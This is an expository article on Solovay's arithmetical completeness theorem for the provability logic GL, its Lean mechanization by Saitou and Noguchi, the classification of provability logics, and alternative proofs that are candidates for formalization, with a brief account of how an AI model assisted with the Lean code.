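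| Löb's theorem | contains IΣ1, Δ1-definable | if T proves Pr(X) → X, then T proves X |

The two versions of the first theorem are not directly comparable. Rosser's version assumes consistency instead of Σ1-soundness, but it needs a stronger base theory because its proof uses the fixed-point lemma.

All five theorems apply to PA without further assumptions, since the library also proves that PA is Δ1-definable and Σ1-sound, and hence consistent. When Palalansoukî announced the second theorem, the result on the independence of Con(T) required all axioms of T to be true of the natural numbers, but the current version requires only Σ1-soundness. Palalansoukî considered the result stronger than Paulson's because IΣ1 is weaker than HF.

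The requirement of Δ1-definability mostly concerns how the axioms are presented. If a program can list the axioms of T, Craig's trick gives an equivalent theory T′ with a mechanical test for its axioms. The trick replaces each axiom with a padded version whose form shows when the program lists the original. The library uses it to extend Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem to every consistent theory that contains IΣ1 and has listable axioms.

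For the second theorem, the same trick shows only that T does not prove Con(T′). Replacing Con(T′) with a consistency sentence for T itself would require T to prove that the two theories have the same theorems. Saitou and Noguchi have not mechanized this step, because it would require a Pr for theories whose axioms are merely listable and a proof of Craig's trick inside arithmetic.

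## The Lean project: proving Solovay's theorem

Once the library contains D1, D2, D3 and the formalized version of Löb's theorem, the easy half of Solovay's theorem needs little more than an induction on derivations in GL. The hard half also needs a finite rooted countermodel for every formula that GL does not prove, and arithmetical sentences that reproduce this countermodel inside the theory. Saitou and Noguchi describe the modal part in detail but say very little about how the sentences are constructed. Their main theorem is Albert Visser's generalization of Solovay's theorem, which also covers theories that prove false Σ1 sentences. Solovay's result for PA is a corollary.

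### Countermodels from a sequent calculus

Where Maggesi and Perini Brogi built their models from lists of formulas, Saitou and Noguchi start from a sequent calculus by Giovanni Sambin and Silvio Valentini. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ consists of two finite sets of formulas, and it means that if every formula in Γ is true, then some formula in Δ is true. The rules for ⊥ and → are the usual propositional ones, and a weakening rule adds formulas on either side. There is only one rule for the box:

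from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

Here □Γ is the set Γ with a box in front of each formula. The extra □A on the left of the premise takes the place of Löb's axiom by letting us assume that A is provable while we prove A.

To see how the calculus produces models, we can try to prove the formula from the worked example, □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), by working backwards. The propositional rules reduce it to

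□(p ∨ q) ⇒ □p, □q.

The box rule allows only one formula on the right, so we have to drop either □p or □q. If we keep □p, the premise we need is

□p, p ∨ q, □(p ∨ q) ⇒ p.

Splitting p ∨ q into cases leaves one case with q in its place. The search is stuck there because no formula occurs on both sides and there is no box on the right. This sequent corresponds to a world where q is true and p is false, which is world 3 of the earlier model. Keeping □q leads to world 2 in the same way, and the starting sequent corresponds to world 1, the root. Together, these worlds form the earlier three-world countermodel.

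The usual completeness proof generalizes this by taking unprovable sequents as worlds. If □B is on the right of an unprovable sequent, the corresponding premise of the box rule is also unprovable, and it yields an accessible world where B is false. The new sequent has □B on the left, along with all the boxed formulas that were already there, so the number of boxed formulas on the left grows with each step. Since every formula in the search is a subformula of the original one, the search must end, and the model is finite.

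This argument would fail if the calculus had a cut rule, which infers Γ ⇒ Δ from Γ ⇒ C, Δ and C, Γ ⇒ Δ. When the rule is read backwards, C can be any formula, so the search would no longer be confined to subformulas. But Saitou and Noguchi also need to show that the calculus proves the same formulas as the axioms of GL, and modus ponens is a form of cut. So they add the rule and use models to show that it is superfluous. Whatever the calculus proves with cut is true in every finite GL-model, and whatever is true in all those models has a proof without cut. This argument gives no procedure for removing cuts from a given proof, but Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito had already mechanized one in Rocq.

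The Lean theorem lists ten equivalent descriptions of GL. They include the axioms, the calculus with and without cut, truth at every world of every finite GL-model, truth at the root of every rooted one, and truth at the root of every tree. A rooted model can be turned into a tree whose worlds are the paths that start at the model's root. Saitou and Noguchi say that their proof of arithmetical completeness needs both the rooted-model version and the tree version, but they don't explain why it needs the tree version.

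Some choices in this part of the library only save labour. The Lean axioms for GL include □A → □□A, although it follows from the others, because Saitou and Noguchi found the derivation a "tedious puzzle". Two of the ten descriptions use only models whose worlds are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the general statements cover only models at one particular level. With numbered worlds, a user can enter a specific countermodel without dealing with this restriction.

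The library also contains the labelled calculus that Maggesi and Perini Brogi use for their proof search. Unlike the HOL Light version, the Lean one includes a machine-checked proof that the search terminates, but it cannot run as a tactic.

The cut-free calculus also gives a short proof of Craig's interpolation theorem for GL, from which the library derives the modal fixed-point theorem. If p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, then there is a formula D, built from the other variables of A(p), such that GL proves D ↔ A(D), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, if A(p) is ¬□p, then D is ¬□⊥. In arithmetic, this means that every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability is also equivalent in PA to Con(PA). Lean can compute D from a derivation in the calculus, but the user has to enter the derivation by hand.

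### The Solovay sentences in the Lean proof

Saitou and Noguchi omit the definition of the Solovay sentences and the proofs of their properties. They say the proof of arithmetical completeness needs both the parameterized and the simultaneous generalized fixed-point lemmas.

The parameterized lemma fits Solovay's approach, which uses the function h. The simultaneous lemma fits an approach that de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna published in 1991. They define one sentence for each world directly, without h, by comparing which refutations come first. The paper's account of the proof is compatible with either approach.

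The rest of the argument does not depend on this choice, because it uses only the limit, consistency and provability lemmas, which Solovay sentences must satisfy under any definition.

### The height of a theory

The Lean development defines the provability logic of a theory T relative to a theory U as the set of modal formulas A such that U proves f(A) for every realization f, where the box stands for provability in T. For Solovay's first theorem, T and U are the same theory. Since a logic is defined as a set of formulas, the theorem for PA is an equation between GL and the provability logic of PA. Soundness is the inclusion of GL in the provability logic of PA, and completeness is the reverse inclusion.

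Visser's generalization uses the height of T, which measures how close T comes to proving its own inconsistency. Let Prⁿ(0 = 1) be the sentence 0 = 1 with Pr applied n times, so Pr⁰(0 = 1) is 0 = 1 and Pr²(0 = 1) is Pr(Pr(0 = 1)). These sentences get weaker as n grows. The height of T, written hgt(T), is the smallest n such that T proves Prⁿ(0 = 1), or infinite if T proves none of them. An inconsistent theory has height 0, and a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency has height 1.

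The modal counterpart of Prⁿ(0 = 1) is □ⁿ⊥, which is true at a world exactly when the world's rank is less than n. (The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain of accessible worlds starting from it, so a world with access to nothing has rank 0.) The main theorem in Saitou and Noguchi is the following:

If T is Δ1-definable and contains IΣ1, the provability logic of T is GL + □^hgt(T) ⊥.

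If the height is infinite, there is no additional axiom and the logic is GL. Soundness is immediate because if T has finite height n, it proves Prⁿ(0 = 1) by definition.

Saitou and Noguchi only outline the proof of completeness, but the missing steps follow from the lemmas in Solovay's proof. Suppose that T has height n and that GL + □ⁿ⊥ does not prove A. Since □ⁿ⊥ has no variables, GL does not prove □ⁿ⊥ → A. By completeness for rooted models, there is a finite GL-model with a root r where □ⁿ⊥ is true and A is false. Let k be the rank of r. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true at r, k is less than n. As before, we add a world 0 with access to every other world and take the Solovay sentences for the enlarged model. T proves σ_r → ¬f(A) by the truth lemma, so it is enough to show that T does not refute σ_r. Suppose for contradiction that T refutes σ_r.

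1. T would prove Pr(¬σ_r), by D1.
2. T would then prove ¬σ_0, because σ_0 implies ¬Pr(¬σ_r) by the consistency lemma.
3. By the limit lemma, T would prove that σ_i holds for some world i other than 0 and r.
4. Each of these worlds is accessible from r, so its rank is less than k. Repeated use of the provability lemma shows that σ_i implies Prᵏ(0 = 1).
5. T would therefore prove Prᵏ(0 = 1), although k is less than its height n.

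If r is the only world besides 0, then k is 0, and step 3 already makes T inconsistent.

The model needs a root because of step 4. If it had other worlds not accessible from r, some of them could have a high rank, and T could prove the disjunction in step 3 without contradicting T's height. If T is Σ1-sound, the root is only a convenience. In that case h actually stays at 0, which is enough to show that T refutes none of the Solovay sentences, whatever the shape of the model.

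The root of the countermodel to □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) has rank 1, so the formula is a law for theories of height 0 or 1 and no others. This agrees with the earlier observation that the worked example needs only the assumption that T does not prove its own inconsistency.

The theorem for PA follows because every Σ1-sound theory has infinite height. Suppose such a theory T proved Prⁿ(0 = 1) for some n greater than 0. This is a Σ1 sentence, so it would be true, and T would prove Prⁿ⁻¹(0 = 1). Repeating the argument shows that T would prove 0 = 1, contradicting its Σ1-soundness. The library contains a separate proof that PA is Σ1-sound, so the provability logic of PA is GL.

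Infinite height is a weaker condition than Σ1-soundness. Assume that ZF, standard set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent, and let T be PA plus the false Σ1 sentence "ZF is inconsistent". If T had finite height, it would prove Prⁿ(0 = 1) for some n, and ZF would prove that T does so. We could then argue in ZF, which proves that the axioms of PA are true. If ZF is inconsistent, then all the axioms of T are true, so T proves only true sentences. Prⁿ(0 = 1) is then false, but T proves it, which is a contradiction. ZF would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So T has infinite height, and its provability logic is GL even though T is not Σ1-sound.

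### A theory of height 1

Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), and let Pr now stand for provability in T. As noted earlier, T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so its height is 1 and, by the main theorem, its provability logic is GL + □⊥.

In this logic, every formula that begins with a box is a theorem, because □⊥ implies □B for every B. To decide whether a formula A is in the logic, we replace each outermost boxed subformula of A with ⊤ and check whether the result is a tautology.

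| Formula | After replacement | In the logic of T? |
|---|---|---|
| □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) | ⊤ → (⊤ ∨ ⊤) | yes |
| □p ∨ □¬p | ⊤ ∨ ⊤ | yes |
| □p → p | ⊤ → p | no |
| ¬□⊥ | ¬⊤ | no |

For this T we can check completeness without the function h or Solovay sentences, because the countermodels have just one world. If the result of the replacement is not a tautology, some assignment of truth values makes it false. We realize each variable as 0 = 0 if the assignment makes it true and as 0 = 1 if it makes it false. T proves the translation of every boxed part, so it refutes f(A), and since T is consistent, it does not prove f(A). For example, if A is □p → p, we realize p as 0 = 1, and f(A) is Pr(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

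Theories of greater height need Solovay sentences. For any finite n, adding Prⁿ(0 = 1) to PA gives a theory of height n, where Pr is provability in PA.

### True laws and the classification

Solovay's second theorem is about which translations are true. In the Lean development it has the same form as the first, except that U is true arithmetic, the set of all sentences true of the natural numbers. If T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, then its provability logic relative to true arithmetic is S. The proof again reduces S to GL using the formulas □B → B.

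For unsound theories, the logic of the true laws is different. Lev Beklemishev showed in 1990 that there are four cases, and Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized this result. The table combines it with the main theorem.

| T | Laws that T proves | Laws that are true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | GL | S | PA |
| Σ1-sound but not sound | GL | D | PA + "PA proves a false Σ1 sentence" |
| not Σ1-sound, infinite height | GL | GL_ω | PA + "ZF is inconsistent" |
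| finite height n | GL + □ⁿ⊥ | GL + □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ + ¬□ⁿ⊥ | PA + ¬Con(PA), with n = 1 |

The logic D, due to Giorgi Japaridze, adds to GL the axiom ¬□⊥ and all formulas □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B). These express two consequences of Σ1-soundness: the theory is consistent, and if it proves that X or Y is provable, then at least one of them is. GL_ω adds to GL only the axioms □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ for every n, which together mean that the theory has no finite height.

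The last row is easy to check for PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory does not prove 0 = 1, so Pr(0 = 1) is false. It does prove Pr(0 = 1), so Pr(Pr(0 = 1)) is true.

The full classification theorem, also Beklemishev's, covers every arithmetical theory U, whether or not its theorems are true. It uses the trace of a logic, which is the set of numbers n such that some formula of the logic fails at a root of rank n in a finite model. GL has an empty trace, while the trace of GL + □ⁿ⊥ contains n and every larger number. The formula F_n, defined as □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, fails exactly at worlds of rank n.

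If infinitely many numbers are missing from the trace of a provability logic, the trace determines the logic, which is GL plus F_n for each n in the trace. If only finitely many are missing, the logic also depends on whether it is contained in S. If it is not, it is GL plus an axiom that is true at exactly the worlds whose rank is one of the missing numbers. If it is, there are three candidates for each trace. When the trace contains every number, these are GL_ω, D and S. The hardest part of the proof is to show that no provability logic with this trace lies strictly between GL_ω and D, or between D and S. One of these two facts needs an arithmetical argument and the other an argument about models.

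### Other readings of the box and the variables

Saitou and Noguchi also formalize completeness theorems for two variations on the translation. In one, □A means that A is both true and provable, so f(□A) is f(A) ∧ Pr(f(A)). Under this reading, □A → A is trivially a law. For every theory of infinite height, the resulting logic is Grz, named after Andrzej Grzegorczyk. The proof translates formulas of Grz into formulas of GL by replacing each □A with A ∧ □A.

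In the other variation, the box keeps its usual meaning but the variables may stand only for sentences built from Pr(0 = 1) using Pr and the propositional connectives. The logic of PA then grows to GL.3, which adds to GL the formulas

□(□A → B) ∨ □(□B → A).

With p for A and q for B, this formula fails at world 1 of the three-world model, because □p is true and q is false at world 2, and □q is true and p is false at world 3. So GL does not prove it, and Solovay's theorem gives a realization of it that PA does not prove. By the theorem on GL.3, no such realization can use only sentences about consistency. In the worked example, Pr(0 = 1) did not separate world 2 from world 3. GL and GL.3 prove the same letterless formulas.

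### What still carries a sorry

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a user state a theorem without proving it. The proofs of both of Solovay's theorems and of the classification don't use `sorry`, but Saitou and Noguchi list two related results that still do.

One goal is to prove that D is a provability logic. The classification restricts which logics can occur, but it does not show that every candidate does. The second row of the table gives D for any theory that is Σ1-sound but not sound, so using it requires a proof that such a theory exists. Saitou and Noguchi want to prove a result that gives D in a different way. For PA, let U be PA plus all sentences Pr(X) → X where X is Σ1. These instances prove all the axioms of D, and since every theorem of U is true, the provability logic of PA relative to U is contained in S. By the classification, it is either D or S.

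To rule out S, we have to show that U does not prove Pr(X) → X for every sentence X. This is where Saitou and Noguchi say they lack partial truth definitions, and one can see why from the following argument. Suppose that U does prove all these sentences. Use the fixed-point lemma to choose an X that says:

The additional axioms used in the first U-proof of Pr(X) → X are not all true.

By supposition, there is such a proof, and it uses finitely many of the additional axioms. We write C for their conjunction. PA can find this proof by calculation, so PA proves X ↔ ¬C. The proof shows that PA + C proves Pr(X) → X, and hence Pr(¬C) → ¬C. PA then proves Pr(¬C) → ¬C without C, because the implication holds trivially if C is false. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬C. This is a contradiction, because C is true and PA proves no false sentences.

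The argument is short, but X has to state that certain axioms are not all true, and it cannot list them because they depend on a proof that X describes. X therefore needs a formula that expresses truth for coded sentences. By Tarski's theorem, which the library contains, no arithmetical formula does this for all sentences. A partial truth definition does it for sentences of limited complexity, which is enough here because the additional axioms of U have limited complexity. Nobody on the project has constructed these formulas yet. The example in the second row of the table also needs one, to express that PA proves a false Σ1 sentence.

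The second missing result is the uniform version of Solovay's first theorem, which gives a single realization that is a counterexample to every formula GL does not prove. Saitou and Noguchi do not say what prevents them from completing it. A standard proof combines countermodels for all these formulas into one infinite model. The proof must then use a single formula σ(x) to handle infinitely many worlds inside the theory, whereas the ordinary proof uses a finite list of sentences.

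### Dates and the use of AI

Saitou and Noguchi identify the first version of the code in which each main result was free of `sorry`. Both incompleteness theorems reached this point on 4 September 2024, and Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem did on 6 April 2025. Saitou and Noguchi state that none of the code for these results was generated by AI up to that point. Anyone can inspect the proofs in the stored versions, but can't tell from those versions alone how the proofs were written.

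A preprint claiming priority for the result appeared much later, in September 2026. In March of that year, the FormalizedFormalLogic website listed Solovay's theorem among the project's results but listed no publications.

The preprint describes a different version of the code from that of April 2025. The work on provability logic now has its own repository. Its entry in Lean's package index, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, shows version 0.1.0, last updated on 30 July 2026. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped reorganize the repository and also helped with the classification theorem. The two tasks together took about three weeks of actual work, which Noguchi considers a substantial gain in speed.

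The human author chose the overall strategy for the main theorems and wrote their formal statements. Claude then wrote the proofs, given directions such as which induction to use. Saitou and Noguchi explain that many proofs in logic go by induction on formulas or on the rules of a calculus and require no new idea. Proofs on paper usually work out a few typical cases and leave the others to the reader, but Lean requires all of them, and Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in writing them out by hand.

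Saitou and Noguchi gave an AI model more freedom in a separate experiment on Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers always reach 0. PA can express this theorem but cannot prove it. The model generated Lean code for this unprovability result, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. Saitou and Noguchi still leave the code out of their reported results because they have not finished checking that its definitions and statements mean what they should.

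## Other proofs of the theorem as candidates for mechanization

In 2009 Joseph Shipman asked on a mailing list which important theorems have essentially only one proof, and Giovanni Sambin proposed Solovay's. Pakhomov recounts this exchange in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (2017) and gives a proof that differs from Solovay's at its central step, the construction of a sentence for each world. Henk instead replaces the truth lemma with a comparison between two Kripke structures, and Becker and Sierra Miranda use no Kripke models.

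None of the three papers reports a machine-checked version of its proof, so the estimates below of what mechanization would save or add are inferences from the published proofs unless a source is cited.

### Explicit sentences instead of fixed points

In the three-world example, the Solovay sentences σ_2 and σ_3 split the false statement "PA is inconsistent" into two cases. Pakhomov makes the split explicit, using the size of the smallest proof of 0 = 1. Consider the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, in which each term is 2 to the power of the one before, and let log\*(x) be the number of terms that are at most x. This function grows extremely slowly. It is 4 for every x from 16 to 65,535, and 5 from there until x reaches 2^65,536. Up to equivalence in PA, Pakhomov's sentences for the example are:

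- F_1: PA is consistent.
- F_2: 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and log\* of the smallest one is even.
- F_3: 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and log\* of the smallest one is odd.

No sentence here refers to itself or to the others. For an arbitrary finite tree, we need some notation. Let T_k be PA with the additional axiom ¬Prᵏ(0 = 1), so that T_0 is PA in effect and T_1 is PA + Con(PA). Take a world a of rank k ≥ 1 with immediate successors b_0 to b_n, listed so that b_n has rank k − 1. For each i < n, the sentence C for b_i states that

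- T_{k−1} has a proof of 0 = 1;
- the smallest such proof x has log\*(x) ≡ i modulo n + 1;
- T_m also has a proof of 0 = 1 with a code below 2^(2^x), where m is the rank of b_i.

The sentence C for b_n states that T_{k−1} is inconsistent and that none of the other cases holds. For the root, C is 0 = 0. F_a is the conjunction of the sentences C for all worlds on the path from the root to a, including a, together with ¬Prᵏ(0 = 1), where k is the rank of a. The sentences C select a path through the tree, and ¬Prᵏ(0 = 1) makes it stop at a.

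These sentences have the properties the proof needs if we add the assumption Pr^(r+1)(0 = 1) to PA, where r is the rank of the root. In the example the assumption is Pr(Pr(0 = 1)), and under it F_1 is equivalent to Solovay's σ_1. The proof needs no extra world 0. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T_r does not prove its own consistency, so F_root is consistent with the assumption. Together, F_root and the assumption refute f(A), so PA does not prove f(A).

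The difficult step is the consistency lemma, that F_a implies ¬Pr(¬F_b) whenever b is accessible from a. In Solovay's proof it follows from the rule for h. Pakhomov instead has to show that a model of PA + F_b exists. The main tool is a version of the Injecting Inconsistencies Theorem that follows from a result in Verbrugge and Visser's *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic* (1994). Let M be a countable non-standard model of a theory T that adds finitely many axioms to PA, and let u be a non-standard number in M. Suppose that, for every standard k, M contains no T-proof of 0 = 1 with length at most uᵏ. Then there is another model of T that agrees with M on all numbers up to u but contains a proof of 0 = 1 only slightly longer than that.

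To see how this works in the example, assume that PA is consistent and take a non-standard model M of it. Any proof of 0 = 1 in M is non-standard. We can therefore choose a non-standard u far below all such proofs, with u + 1 a term of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, .... The theorem gives a model whose smallest proof d of 0 = 1 satisfies

2^(u+1) < d < 2^(2^u).

We don't know d exactly, but log\* has the same value throughout this interval. We choose which term u + 1 is, and this determines whether log\*(d) is even or odd, so we can get a model of either F_2 or F_3. We could not use the parity of d itself, because the theorem controls only the rough size of d. When the successors of a have different ranks, we sometimes need to apply the theorem a second time to add the proof below 2^(2^x).

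PA itself must prove the consistency lemma, but its language cannot refer directly to infinite models. Pakhomov therefore argues in ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. Two appendices show that ACA₀ proves the Injecting Inconsistencies Theorem and the Omitting Types Theorem. The proof of the first uses the second, which is a tool for constructing models without elements of a specified kind.

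A mechanization of Pakhomov's proof would not need the function h or the generalized fixed-point lemmas. This is a small gain in Lean, where both lemmas already exist. It would still need the ordinary fixed-point lemma because, as Pakhomov notes, the proof relies on the second incompleteness theorem and on results by Pavel Pudlák that use this lemma.

This proof would require large additions to the Lean library. The library reasons about an arbitrary model of arithmetic from outside, but the proof needs models as coded objects inside ACA₀, which brings back a level of nesting that the library avoids. The coding of proofs is also a problem. Pakhomov warns that the results about proof lengths are sensitive to it, and codes formulas so that the binary length of a code equals the length of the formula. In the Lean library, a derivation of the formula with code x contains the code of the set {x},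 which is 2^x. The derivation's code is therefore at least x bits long, which is exponential in the length of the formula. Someone would have to define a proof predicate that codes proofs more compactly and show in PA that it gives the same provable sentences. Pakhomov proposes a similar replacement for extending the method to other theories.

### Models of PA as worlds

Solovay's proof reproduces a finite model inside PA by means of sentences. Henk, in the report of 2011, compares the finite model with a Kripke structure whose worlds are themselves models of PA. This requires an accessibility relation that fits the provability predicate:

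Pr(X) is true in M if and only if X is true in every model accessible from M.

Interpretations suggest a candidate for the accessibility relation between models. An interpretation of a theory S in a theory T translates the language of S into that of T so that T proves the translation of every axiom of S. Every model of T then contains an internal model of S, whose domain is the set of elements that satisfy a certain formula. If a model's internal models of PA counted as accessible from it, every model would be accessible from itself, because PA interprets itself trivially, and Pr(X) → X would be true in all of them.

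Henk therefore also requires T to have a truth predicate for the internal model. T must prove that this predicate respects the connectives and quantifiers, and that every axiom of S is true. The quantifier "every" is part of the sentence T proves, so in a non-standard model of T it also covers non-standard axioms. Henk calls such an interpretation strong. If T strongly interprets S, T proves that all theorems of S are true, and hence that S is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the kind Henk considers strongly interprets itself.

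A model N is accessible from M if M contains N as an internal model given by a strong interpretation. If Pr(X) is true in M, then X is true in N, because the truth predicate holds of all theorems of PA. If Pr(X) is false in M, then M satisfies the statement that PA + ¬X is consistent. The usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem, carried out inside M, then gives an internal model where X is false.

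The link to the finite model is a bisimulation that matches each model satisfying σ_i with world i, for i other than 0. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Variables.** p is true at i exactly when f(p) is true in the matching model. This follows from the choice of f(p) and the fact that no model satisfies two Solovay sentences.
- **Forth.** If M satisfies σ_i and N is accessible from M, then N satisfies σ_j for some j with i ≺ j. This follows from the provability lemma.
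- **Back.** If M satisfies σ_i and i ≺ j, then some model accessible from M satisfies σ_j. This follows from the consistency lemma.

In the example, every model accessible from a model of σ_1 satisfies σ_2 or σ_3, and both kinds occur. No model is accessible from a model of σ_2 or σ_3, because Pr(0 = 1) is true there and no model satisfies 0 = 1. Matching worlds agree on all modal formulas, so f(A) is false in every model of σ_1, and PA does not prove f(A).

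Henk finds this ending more intuitive than Solovay's, which relies on the soundness of PA. But this proof still needs an assumption about PA at an earlier step, where it uses a model of σ_1. Such a model exists only if PA does not refute σ_1.

Henk describes the result as a new perspective on a known proof and explains how the conditions above correspond to the cases of the truth lemma. A mechanization along these lines would replace an induction of about a page with a theory of interpretations and a completeness proof inside PA.

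Another version would take less work to formalize. Henk (2014), in *Kripke Models Built from Models of Arithmetic*, calls any relation with the property displayed above an arithmetical accessibility relation and presents three. The definition also holds if we let M access N whenever N satisfies every sentence X for which Pr(X) is true in M. If Pr(Y) is false in M, then no finite set of these sentences X implies Y in PA, since otherwise Pr(Y) would be true in M by D1 and D2. So the sentences are jointly consistent with PA and ¬Y, and the ordinary completeness theorem gives a suitable N. The Lean library already has everything this argument uses, but the Solovay sentences and their lemmas would stay the same.

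### A failed proof search instead of a countermodel

Solovay's construction needs a finite object showing that GL does not prove A. This can be a Kripke model, but Becker and Sierra Miranda obtain a different kind of object from proof search in a sequent calculus. Their calculus is a close variant of the one in the Lean library.

They treat the search as a game between two players. The verifier tries to show that a sequent has a proof, and the refuter tries to show that it has none. Play starts at ⇒ A, and a player who cannot move on their turn loses.

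1. If some formula occurs on both sides, or ⊥ occurs on the left, the sequent is provable. It is the refuter's turn, but there are no moves.
2. Otherwise, if some implication still needs splitting, the refuter moves. For B → C on the left, the refuter adds either B to the right or C to the left. For B → C on the right, the refuter adds B to the left and C to the right.
3. If nothing needs splitting, the verifier chooses a formula □B on the right. The new sequent has B on the right. On its left are □B, all boxed formulas that were already on the left, and those formulas without their outer box.

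The refuter chooses a side in step 2 because a proof must deal with both cases. The verifier chooses in step 3 because one box that leads to a proof is enough.

Every play ends because each move of the verifier puts a new boxed subformula of A on the left, which is also why the backward search in the Lean project ends. One of the players therefore has a winning strategy, by a theorem of Ernst Zermelo. A winning strategy for the verifier yields a proof of A, so if A has no proof, the refuter can always win.

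Once we fix a winning strategy for the refuter, only the verifier has choices left, with finitely many boxes to choose from at each turn. The possible plays thus form a finite tree whose nodes are the points where it is the verifier's turn. As before, we add a node 0 below the first one. In the worked example, the verifier can choose □p or □q and is stuck after the refuter's reply, so the nodes again correspond to worlds 1, 2 and 3 of the earlier model.

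Becker and Sierra Miranda define a sentence λ_x for each node x using the simultaneous fixed-point lemma, without first defining a function h. In the example, PA proves:

- λ_0 ↔ ¬Pr(¬λ_1);
- λ_1 ↔ Pr(¬λ_1) ∧ ¬Pr(¬λ_2) ∧ ¬Pr(¬λ_3);
- λ_2 ↔ Pr(¬λ_1) ∧ Pr(¬λ_2) ∧ "the smallest proof of ¬λ_2 is smaller than any proof of ¬λ_3".

The equivalence for λ_3 is like that for λ_2, with 2 and 3 exchanged. We can still think of a function that climbs the tree, but it moves only to immediate successors, so it cannot jump from 0 to 2 as Solovay's h can. The definition relies on each node having a single immediate predecessor. If the Lean proof defines its sentences in a similar way, that would explain why it needs the tree version of modal completeness.

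The truth lemma changes accordingly. Solovay's version covers every formula at every world. The new version covers only formulas that occur in the sequent at x, for each node x other than 0:

- if B is on the left at x, then T proves λ_x → f(B);
- if B is on the right at x, then T proves λ_x → ¬f(B).

Here f(p) is the disjunction of the sentences λ_x for the nodes x with p on the left. If □B is on the left at x, then by step 3 of the game B is on the left at every later node y, so T proves λ_y → f(B) for each such y. T also proves that λ_x implies that the disjunction of these λ_y is provable, and hence that λ_x implies Pr(f(B)). The argument does not use transitivity of the tree or the truth of GL's axioms at its nodes. Becker and Sierra Miranda point out that the tree is not a model of GL when read as a Kripke model whose relation is immediate succession. It satisfies only enough instances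 of the axioms to show that A is unprovable.

The proof also avoids cut elimination, a difficult part of the theory of the calculus. Arithmetical completeness needs only the fact that GL proves whatever the calculus proves, which can be checked one rule at a time. The converse, that the calculus proves every theorem of GL, requires cut elimination. Logicians disputed for years whether Silvio Valentini's proof of cut elimination had a gap, until a machine-checked version confirmed the proof.

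### Two provability predicates at once

For GL this approach replaces one finite object with another, but it makes a greater difference for ER, a logic with two boxes. Let T₀ be contained in T₁, and suppose that T₁ proves Pr₀(X) → X for every sentence X, where Pr₀ is provability in T₀. For example, T₀ could be IΣ1 and T₁ PA, or T₀ could be PA and T₁ ZF. ER describes what T₀ proves about provability in the two theories. Both boxes obey the laws of GL, each box satisfies □ᵢA → □ⱼ□ᵢA for the other box □ⱼ, and there is one further axiom:

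□₁(□₀A → A).

These axioms are not complete for any class of Kripke frames. (A frame is a set of worlds with an accessibility relation for each box, without truth values for the variables.) Suppose v is accessible from w by the relation for □₁. The further axiom then requires v to access itself by the relation for □₀, since otherwise we could make A false at v alone, and □₀A → A would fail there. But under Löb's axiom for □₀, no world can access itself by that relation. So no world can access any world by the relation for □₁, and □₁⊥ is true in every frame for ER. However, ER does not prove □₁⊥; proving it would mean that T₀ proves T₁ inconsistent.

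Timothy Carlson, who first proved arithmetical completeness for ER, used models of a weaker logic that satisfy enough instances of the further axiom. Visser later used models with a topology, which are no longer finite.

In the game for ER, each sequent has a label, 0 or 1, for the theory in which the reasoning takes place. Under label 1, the refuter can also add A to the left whenever □₀A is there. This move has the effect of the further axiom without requiring a world that accesses itself, and the refuter's winning strategy is still a finite tree. The function now moves to a node with label i only if there is a proof in Tᵢ that it will not stay there.

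The truth lemma needs extra care at a node x with label 1. The function reached x because T₁ refutes λ_x, but T₀ may not refute it, so T₀ proves only that the function ends at x or later. So if □₀B is on the left at x, B must be on the left at x as well as at later nodes, and the additional move ensures this. Becker and Sierra Miranda plan to apply the method to other provability logics, including interpretability logics and GLP, which has infinitely many boxes.

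### Comparing the candidates

The last column of the table is inference. The other columns follow the papers.

| Proof | Fixed points | Kripke completeness of GL | Base theory | Reuse of mechanized parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakhomov | none in the sentences, but the theorems it relies on use them | yes, for trees | PA, through ACA₀ | modal completeness and second incompleteness; the model theory and a new coding of proofs are missing |
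| Henk | as in Solovay's proof | yes | PA | nearly everything in the Lean proof; the accessibility relation is missing |
| Becker and Sierra Miranda | simultaneous lemma | no | elementary arithmetic | sequent calculus, derivability conditions and simultaneous lemma; the tree of plays and the new truth lemma are missing |

For GL alone, none of these proofs would now save much work in Lean, because the library already contains the steps they avoid. The proof by Becker and Sierra Miranda is the best candidate for new work, because it reuses the parts of the library that took the most work and its method would extend the mechanized results to ER. It would also remove the need to mechanize Segerberg's theorem in a proof assistant that has the derivability conditions but no completeness theorem for GL, such as Isabelle with Paulson's development.

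### How little arithmetic is enough

Becker and Sierra Miranda assume only elementary arithmetic (EA), which has induction for bounded formulas and axioms for exponentiation. Their sentences compare smallest proofs, and EA proves that every provable sentence has a smallest proof. Adopting this argument would not be enough to move the Lean library to EA, because the library codes formulas and proofs by primitive recursion in models of IΣ1. EA does not prove that every primitive recursive function has a value for every input, so the coding would have to be rebuilt with explicit bounds.

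IΔ0+Ω1 is a theory of bounded arithmetic, weaker than EA, in which lengths of numbers can grow polynomially but not exponentially. Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic*, named the provability logics of IΔ0+Ω1 and the related theory S¹₂ as the first of three great open problems in the field. Berarducci and Verbrugge, in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic* (1991), proved that the provability logic of IΔ0+Ω1 contains GL, the provability logic of PA. Whether it contains anything more is still open.

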